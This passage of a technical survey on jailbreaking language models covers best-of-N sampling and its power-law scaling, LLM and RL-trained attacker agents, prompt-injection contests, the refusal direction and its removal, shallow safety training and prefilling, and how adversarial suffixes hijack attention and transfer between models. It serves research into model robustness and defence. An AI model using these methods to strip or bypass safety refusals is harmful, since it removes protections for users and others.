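Some of the success comes from repeating the request, but the random changes add to it. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, trying 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 24% of the time, 3.5 times the rate for sending the unaltered request 500 times. When resent, a successful version produced another harmful response only about 20% of the time. The search had therefore mostly found prompts that happened to draw a harmful response once, not prompts that reliably changed the model's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues, who resampled unaltered requests, also suspect that safety training makes some harmful answers unlikely rather than impossible.

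### What the power law means

Across many models, the average success rate after $N$ tries roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b}.$$

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, correspond to $a\approx3.2$ and $b\approx0.28$. With these values, each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves $-\log(\text{ASR})$, and the curve gives a success rate of 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the success rate after 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

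The law describes an average over requests, and no single request follows it. We therefore can't conclude from the curve that any given request will succeed if the attacker keeps trying, or predict when it will. As in the limerick example, a request with a chance $p$ of success per try fails $N$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially as $N$ grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the same data and found that individual requests behaved this way.

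The power law comes from the mixture of easy and hard requests. Suppose one request has a 10% chance of success per try and another has a 0.1% chance. After 100 tries the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second has a 9.5% chance of having done so, for an average of 55%. After 1,000 tries the average is 82%, and all of the increase comes from the harder request. With many requests of varying difficulty, there are always some that are just becoming breakable. If the density of requests near $p=0$ is $Cp^{b-1}$, the average failure rate for large $N$ is

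$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N\,Cp^{b-1}\,dp\;\approx\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. (When failures are rare, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is the same law.) Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law can appear only if the density has this shape.

The law therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model. A different set of requests could give a different exponent or no power law. Llama 3 8B did not follow one, because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate. A request that works once in a million tries also looks the same in the data as one that never works. If 5% of requests were truly impossible, the success rate would level off at 95%, however well a power law had fitted the earlier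 tries.

Even the exponent may not be constant. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that difficulty varies according to a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. The exponent then grows slowly with the number of tries, approaching

$$\nu\approx\frac{\log z}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much difficulty varies and $z$ is the number of tries relative to what a typical request needs. Fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request, the model predicted success rates at 10,000. This would make a fixed power law too optimistic about safety over long attacks. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were in fact consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

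Other researchers reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli suggests this may only reflect the size of the benchmark, since the average starts to behave like a single request once only a few hard requests are left. Most of these experiments added random noise to the embeddings of five small open models, although a check with altered characters supported the same structure.

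This assumes that the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variety has to come from either the prompt or the system under attack. If neither varies, 100 tries are equivalent to one. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses for each request by the number of tries, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments. The formula also doesn't apply to searches such as GCG, where each try builds on the last.

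### Language models as attackers

A language model can read a refusal and write a different prompt, using only the text of each reply and no probabilities. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested a very simple version of this. They gave each of four reasoning models a harmful aim and general instructions, then let it hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. There were 70 aims, and judge models scored the harm in every reply from 0 to 5.

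The reported success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 aims received the maximum score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 achieved the maximum score on 90% of aims against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its plan to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximum-score reply on 90% of aims, GPT-4o on 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%.

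Two control experiments suggest that the attacker's skill mattered. When the researchers put the harmful requests directly to the targets, the average harm score was below 0.6 for every model. With DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the aims, only four of 900 replies received the maximum score.

Adding scores and a record of earlier attempts turns this kind of conversation into a search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary method, which keeps a pool of attempts and repeatedly varies the better ones. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts with their results and proposed eight new ones. The program ran these against the target system, and a critic model scored each from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no result would not have measured partial progress, and the researchers did not find log-probabilities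 useful either.

They tested the search on prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a program checks whether the agent took the attacker's chosen action. The search could make up to 800 queries per task. The table shows results with no added defence, alongside results for AgentDojo's own fixed attack. The last column covers only the tasks where the search succeeded.

| Model | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
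|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

GPT-5 Mini would have looked perfectly robust in a test that used only the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues tested various attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the team checked the successes by hand.

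Newer models can be much harder to attack. The adaptive tree search succeeded only about 10% of the time against recent Anthropic models, though the aims and the judging were different.

### Training a model to find prompts

The attackers described so far used a language model without further training. Nasr and colleagues also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. In each session, the attacker made five attempts and received the target's response and a score after each. They used the results of 32 sessions per task to update the attacker's weights.

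This attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers, the defence that had stopped nearly all standard GCG attacks. Best-of-N had reached 52%, but the tests allowed different numbers of tries, which explains part of the gap. A more direct comparison used a defence that adds a protective prompt. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against it, and a gradient search succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker didn't need the target's gradients, but some of its scores used token probabilities.

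Training an attacker against a score can reward attacks that provide no information about the defence. In one test, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it.

An investigator agent is a model trained to turn a description of a behaviour into a prompt that should produce it. The developer trains it once and can then give it new descriptions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) began by collecting ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, which is easy, and training the investigator on the harder task of predicting each prompt from its response.

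The investigator then practised on the responses they wanted. For each response $y$ it wrote several prompts, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that made the target more likely to produce $y$. The full objective has two more terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]+\beta_1 H(p_\theta)-\beta_2 H(p_\theta,p_m).$$

Here $p_m$ is the target model and $p_\theta$ is the investigator. The first term rewards prompts that trigger the target behaviour. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is higher when they are more varied. The third penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, which keeps them readable. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weights on variety and readability.

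When training did not encourage enough variety, the investigator often learned only one strategy. For example, an investigator trained to elicit limericks might always put a limerick in its prompt and ask the chatbot to repeat it. To avoid this, Li and colleagues trained a series of investigators and penalised each one for writing prompts that earlier ones would have written.

When the target is a description of a behaviour rather than a specific response, the search needs an extra step. Li and colleagues first trained a model to write a response that a judge would accept as an example of the behaviour, then used the investigator to find a prompt that would elicit that response. Searching directly for prompts whose responses satisfied the judge worked much worse.

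The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of target: harmful requests, common misconceptions, and signs of disorders listed in a psychiatric manual. A target counted as a success if any of 25 prompts worked.

| Training | Harmful requests | Misconceptions | Signs of disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting prompts only | 42% | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| One round of practice | 98% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
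| Full series | 98% | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Practice made a large difference for harmful requests, which the target had learned to refuse. It barely mattered for misconceptions, probably because plausible questions already drew false answers within 25 tries. The paper also reports much better results than GCG, but it takes GCG's figures from tests on Llama 2, so the comparison is weak.

If a behaviour is very rare, the investigator may never see a success to learn from. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on work at the research lab Transluce, presents an estimate of rare behaviour that can be used as a smoother reward.

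### Prompts a real user might write

No user will type a GCG suffix by accident, so such a suffix shows what a determined attacker could do. A filter that flags improbable text can often catch it. A readable prompt is harder to filter, and it may also describe a situation that arises without an attacker.

Finding realistic inputs matters less for a classifier, because testers can measure its ordinary mistakes separately by running it on thousands of unaltered, labelled photographs and counting the wrong labels. The same approach misses rare unsafe behaviour in a chatbot. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it, yet it would happen about ten times a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Testers have to search for such failures, and what they learn about ordinary use depends on whether the search finds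 prompts that people might really write.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts of this kind in six recent open-weight models and found more than 1,300 patterns in which a single user message led to unexpected behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about ethics in Russian, and another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to someone asking how to clean kitchen tiles. Other responses were clearly dangerous, such as those encouraging self-harm. The behaviours ranged in frequency from about 1% of responses to the prompt to almost all of them.

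The researchers used two search methods, one that evolved prompts with white-box access and one that generated and tested many prompts without it. Both methods depended on the judge, and an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The researchers therefore had people label responses and revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the human ones.

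Readable prompts aren't always realistic, though. Many of the prompts that Li and colleagues' investigator found for harmful requests were fluent but obviously adversarial, while those it found for misconceptions looked much more like normal questions. Even a realistic prompt may be one that hardly anyone would write, so a list of failures can't show how often users will encounter them.

### People against automated search

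In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people still outperformed automated methods at finding worst-case inputs. They argued that many successful attacks rely on techniques such as social engineering or conversation over several turns, which are hard to express as a loss function. This is a good argument against searches that swap tokens, but a weaker one against language-model attackers, which can also hold a conversation and try to persuade.

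Later that year, Nasr and colleagues directly compared human attackers with their evolutionary search. They ran a prompt-injection contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and gave some of the same tasks to the search. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 shared combinations of task, model and defence, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each task and the search had only one run. Its results varied a lot between runs. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success on every task, at least one of two runs would succeed on about 90% of tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, so the true gain would be smaller, but the researchers expect more runs to help considerably.

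Individuals had less of an advantage over the search than the crowd did. Only three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best succeeded on 75% of them, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants could also put more effort into some tasks than others. The evidence therefore supports the 2025 claim for a large crowd against one search run, but not for a typical contestant against a well-built search. People may still be better at inventing new kinds of attack, since Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those the search found.

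Larger contests show how much effort people need to find successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. They held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, of which 8,648 (12.8%) succeeded. This average combines beginners and experts, so it is a poor guide to the worst case, and it can't show whether an automated search would have done better on the same tasks.

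The security company Gray Swan, whose platform hosted the contest, now runs such events regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of its prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. A larger one that autumn offered $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that skilled contestants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and that the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust and that attacking agents takes more technical skill. Fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, so it is harder to assemble a large crowd of skilled attackers.

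## What a successful input changes inside the model

A suffix found by GCG usually means nothing to a reader, yet it can make the model answer in full instead of refusing. Researchers have traced much of this effect to the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. In many chat models, one direction in the space of these vectors is strongly linked to refusing, and successful suffixes weaken the activations along it. Safety training also tends to change mainly the first few tokens of a response, so if an input gets the model past those tokens, the model often completes the answer.

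### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found this direction by comparing averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the response. At a given layer and position, the refusal direction is

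$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. It gives one candidate for each layer and position, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on other instructions.

They then tested whether the direction affects behaviour. To strengthen it, they added $r$ to the activations at one layer. To remove it, they subtracted the part of every activation that lies along it:

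$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers and $\hat r$ were $(0,1)$, the activation $(3,4)$ would become $(3,0)$.

Both tests worked on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction at every layer and position made the models answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse.

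Removing the direction barely affected the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school maths problems. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, which covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that the direction might represent harm or danger.

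### More than one direction

A single direction can control refusal well, but later work found that it does not fully describe refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions using gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They found several that control refusal independently, as well as cones of directions in which any mixture with positive weights also works. Removing a direction found by gradient descent lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less, on average, than removing one found by averaging.

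Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example because a request is missing information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of these directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the main difference was how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

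A model can also internally represent a request as harmful without refusing it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens. *HARC* (2026) used such directions to compare three jailbreaks. DAN, a role-play prompt, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, made a request register as harmless even though the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both signals. With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly after the model had begun to answer, but too late to change the response.

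### Safety training that is only a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why a late signal may have so little effect. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text that an apology rarely leads into instructions, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making the apology likely.

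"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. This is probably a result of how the models are trained. People who write example responses don't begin to comply and then refuse halfway through. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for how it would continue one.

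Suppose a chatbot asked for a limerick begins with "Here" 90% of the time and, when it does, completes the limerick 90% of the time. The chance of a limerick is then 81%. Shallow training might reduce the first probability to 0.01% and leave the second unchanged, so limericks almost disappear. A suffix that raises the probability of "Here" to 50% would then raise the chance of a limerick to 45%. If training had also reduced the second probability to 1%, the same suffix would produce a limerick only 0.5% of the time.

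Prefilling showed the same pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 artificial examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and switch abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in harmless requests to keep the model useful.

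| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Forcing an opening phrase should therefore stop being enough once training also makes the rest of the answer unlikely. Training methods are moving in this direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. Models trained with it also resisted prefilling better. A search that rewards whole responses might still succeed against such a model.

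The late signal could also be used as a defence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones deep into a response. The distinction is clearest when the software inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

### How suffixes capture attention

Information moves between tokens only through attention. This part of each layer updates a token's activation using a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens before it. A suffix sits just before the template tokens, and the model forms the start of its response at those template tokens.

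Arditi and colleagues studied one successful suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. Adding random tokens to the requests left the refusal signal high, while adding the suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless requests. The suffix also caused the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the signal to shift weight from the request to the suffix.

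Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B. They measured how much a group of tokens $T$ contributes to the attention output $y$ at the last template token:

$$D_T=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in T}y_i\big)\cdot y}{\|y\|^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the contribution of token $i$. If the suffix contributes $(3,1)$ and everything else contributes $(1,-1)$, the total is $(4,0)$ and the suffix's share is $12/16=0.75$. GCG suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times as large as those of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the attention output, and the request supplied almost none.

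Two interventions showed that this pathway matters. Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly every successful attack fail, even when the researchers forced the response to begin with "Sure". Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

The suffixes also did more than produce the opening phrase that the search optimised for. When the researchers prefilled that phrase, adding a GCG suffix still made success more likely, and blocking the pathway still stopped most attacks.

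Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. This cut attack success on three models from 60% to between 9% and 24%, and reduced benchmark scores by about two percentage points at most. They tested this defence on suffixes they already had, so an attack designed to get around it might succeed more often.

### Searching for an internal change

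If successful suffixes share an internal effect, a search could optimise for that effect instead of a target phrase. The search would not depend on guessing how the model would begin a compliant answer, and it could score a suffix before the model generates any text.

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, searched for inputs that move the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and drew a line between the centres of the two groups. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, unaltered harmful requests were on average 85.0 units from the harmless centre along that line. The average was 72.6 units for requests with failed GCG suffixes and 45.5 for those with successful ones. Using movement along the line as GCG's objective raised the success rate on Llama-2-13B-Chat from 26.15% to 62.31%.

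The objective does not measure the content of the answer, and optimising it too far produced answers unrelated to the request. For example, a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead also makes the request look harmless. Lin and colleagues therefore had to combine the internal score with a check on the response, stopping each search as soon as a judge model found a successful answer.

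The other activation-based objectives have had mixed results. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's usual loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. They optimised each suffix for one request and tested it on many. The average success rate rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) added a term that rewards movement away from the refusal direction. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best of six settings raised the success rate only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

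Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, dropped the target phrase entirely. The broadest of their five objectives minimises the refusal signal over all $N$ layers and all token positions $P$ in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N|P|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_{p\in P}\big(h_p^{(\ell)}\cdot\hat r\big)^2.$$

A 200-step search on Llama-2-7B-Chat produced one suffix for each objective, and each suffix was then tested on new requests. The results depend almost entirely on how success is judged.

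| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 39% | 0% |
| Standard GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Refusal signal at one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Refusal signal at all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues conclude from the middle column that suppressing the signal everywhere works best, and that refusal is therefore spread across the model. But the same test counted 39% of unaltered requests as successes, although none of them drew a harmful answer. In the HarmBench column, the differences between suffixes are all small and give no reason to prefer the broadest objective.

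Removing the direction worked far better than any suffix meant to suppress it. This may be partly because a suffix can't change the activations for the request, since each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The suffix can influence the template tokens and the response only through attention.

A harmless target gives a clearer comparison with token-forcing. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, computed a direction for answering in German by averaging activations on German and English versions of the same text. Adding this direction to the activations at the template tokens gave a set of target activations $t$. A GCG-style search then looked for a suffix $s$ that would bring the model's own activations $a$ as close as possible to them:

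$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\big\|a_{\ell,p}(x\,\Vert\,s)-t_{\ell,p}\big\|^2.$$

On 30 English questions, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 86.7% of the time with these suffixes, close to the 90% achieved by adding the direction itself. Forcing a German opening phrase worked 36.7% of the time. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 96.7% and 83.3%. Akar tried only one opening phrase, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

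The method had no consistent advantage on refusal. Out of 22 harmful requests, matching activations succeeded on six with Gemma and nine with Qwen, while token-forcing succeeded on three with Gemma and eleven with Qwen. Adding the direction directly made Gemma give harmful answers to only half of the requests, which limited what an input imitating it could achieve. Results on the two tasks may also differ because almost any German answer counts as a success, whereas a response that avoids refusing can still be useless.

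### Crossing a boundary or switching off a response

Image attacks work because a classifier adds up many tiny changes to a picture, and their sum can move it across a nearby boundary between two labels. Attacks on chat models seem more like switching off a learned response. The strongest evidence is that removing the refusal direction leaves exam scores almost unchanged, so the model must still have the abilities it needs to answer. The base-model experiment also supports this, because a few words of apology were enough to make the model look safe.

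The two accounts overlap if refusing is a kind of classification. Lin and colleagues found that successful suffixes moved harmful requests towards the harmless group, much as an adversarial example moves a picture towards another class. PAIR's effect on the harmfulness signal fits this description well, but DAN's does not, because the request still registered as harmful. How well the description fits also varies between models. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested, but much less in MPT 7B.

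"Nearby" has a precise meaning only for the classifier, where a limit on pixel changes can define it. A suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens has no comparable measure of size, and distances between activations can't be converted into distances between texts.

There is also better evidence that a model keeps its ability to answer when its activations are edited than when its prompt is altered. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts tend to make models less capable, so a suffix may both switch off refusal and make the answer worse.

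## When a found input works on other prompts and other models

An input optimised for particular prompts on a particular model may also work on other prompts or models. Researchers call an input universal if it works on many prompts, and say it transfers between models if it works on a model the search never used. An input can have one property without the other. Akar optimised a single suffix on 22 harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B, and it succeeded on 45.5% of those requests and 31.8% of 22 new ones. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family, it succeeded on none.

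A searcher can aim for both properties by adding up losses:

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{m}\sum_{q}\mathcal{L}_m(q,s).$$

Here $s$ is the shared input, $q$ runs over a set of prompts and $m$ over a set of surrogate models. The searcher hopes an input that works on all of these will also work on prompts and models outside the two sets.

### Transfer between classifiers

For images, $s$ can be a single pattern of small pixel changes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes patterns, almost invisible to people, that made a classifier mislabel most of the photographs they were added to. The patterns also worked well on other networks.

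How well an attack transfers from a surrogate to the target depends on the attacker's goal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that examples meant to cause any mistake transferred easily, while examples meant to produce a chosen wrong label almost never carried that label to another network. A second network might also misclassify a photograph altered to pass as an ostrich, but it would give the photograph a different wrong label.

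When the search attacked several surrogate models at once, a large share of the targeted examples also received the attacker's chosen label from a model not used in the search. The search minimises the sum of the surrogates' losses, so it favours changes that affect all of them over changes that exploit a peculiarity of one. Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, also misclassified some of the resulting images.

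Later methods report very high average success rates, but these can overstate transfer when they include the surrogates, the networks used in the search. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average of over 98.6% for its best ensemble attack, but four of the seven networks in that average are surrogates. An older method in the same comparison averaged 94.8% over all seven networks and 89.3% over the three that were not surrogates.

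The most influential explanation of transfer is that networks learn the same fragile patterns from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, using their relabelled images, which carry information about their new labels only in changes too small for people to notice. They made these changes with a ResNet-50, then trained five other architectures on the images. The architectures that learned most from the images, judged by accuracy on ordinary photographs, were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures is a small sample, but a separate result by Nakkiran also supports this explanation. Nakkiran built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing useful.

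*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile patterns are entangled with the ones people recognise. It found that surrogates trained to be robust produced more transferable examples than ordinary surrogates did, for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### One suffix for many requests

Wallace and colleagues had found short word sequences that worked on many texts. Zou and colleagues did the same for jailbreaks by running GCG on 25 harmful requests at once. They scaled each request's gradient so that none could dominate, and added a request only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The finished suffix succeeded on 98% of new requests on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 88% of the requests used in the search and 84% of new ones.

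The Llama 2 result is odd because GCG succeeded only 56% of the time when it optimised a separate suffix for each request. A suffix that must work on 25 requests should be harder to find than a suffix for a single request.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found the same pattern with suffixes that were each optimised for a single request. They made 50 suffixes and tried each on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, the suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Choosing the best of 50 after testing inflates the top score somewhat, but they report that even a randomly chosen suffix did better on average than the one made for the request.

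A perfect search would always find a suffix at least as good as a borrowed one, so this result means that GCG must often miss a working suffix when one exists. Huang and colleagues found that results varied a lot between random seeds, and that some requests consistently yielded stronger suffixes than others. They also suspect that forcing the model to produce a fixed phrase leads the search to poor local solutions.

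Searching for longer does not necessarily improve transfer. Zou and colleagues noticed that running GCG for all 500 steps could reduce transfer to other models, as if the suffix had become too specialised. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern across prompts. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded on other prompts 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for suffixes with a low loss. But the comparison used only 15 suffixes from five models, so the high-loss suffixes may have come from models that produce better suffixes.

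### What predicts success on a new request

Ball and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale. For each of four small chat models, they took 100 harmful questions and ran GCG 100 times on each, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested every suffix on the other 99 questions, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. A judge model scored the responses. In a check, its scores matched people's judgments 98.65% of the time.

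Some suffixes worked on many questions, and some questions were vulnerable to many different suffixes. A suffix could also fail on the question it was optimised for but succeed on others, as Huang and colleagues had found.

To explain the differences, Ball and colleagues measured activations at the end of the prompt. If $a_p$ is the activation for question $p$ alone, $a_{p,s}$ the activation with suffix $s$ added, and $v$ the refusal direction, then

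$$\text{refusal connectivity}=a_p\cdot v,\qquad \text{suffix push}=a_p\cdot v-a_{p,s}\cdot v.$$

Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the question triggers the refusal signal, and suffix push measures how much the suffix weakens it. The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to the refusal direction $v$. For example, if $v=(0,1)$ and a suffix moves the activation from $(3,4)$ to $(5,1)$, the refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

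Suffix push was the best predictor on three of the models. With the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on the other models. On Vicuna, refusal connectivity was a stronger predictor than suffix push, and questions that triggered a strong refusal signal were much harder to jailbreak. The orthogonal shift had a small effect, raising the odds of success on two models and lowering them on the other two.

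Similarity in meaning between the original question and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while the three activation measures together explained between 19% and 69%. A suffix made for a question about fraud is therefore about as likely to work on a question about weapons as on another question about fraud.

The measures are more useful for sorting existing suffixes than for producing new ones. When Ball and colleagues reworded questions to change their refusal connectivity, the correlation with success was in the expected direction but weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Rewarding orthogonal shift during the search raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.45% to at most 2.65%, and rewarding suffix push had a similarly small effect. A suffix can succeed on a question only if it stops the model refusing, so suffix push partly measures success itself,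 which makes the strong correlation between them less surprising.

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 often worked on Qwen, but the reverse was rare. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker safety training. But with only one pair of models, it is hard to tell whether the Llama suffixes were better or Qwen was easier to attack. Suffixes also transferred most readily between questions on Qwen.

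### GCG's transfer in 2023, and attempts to repeat it

A jailbreak resembles a targeted attack on a classifier, because the attacker wants one particular outcome rather than any mistake. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that targeted attacks transfer poorly from a single surrogate. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna together, and another on Vicuna and Guanaco, a second family of open chat models. They tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests.

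| Model (2023) | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
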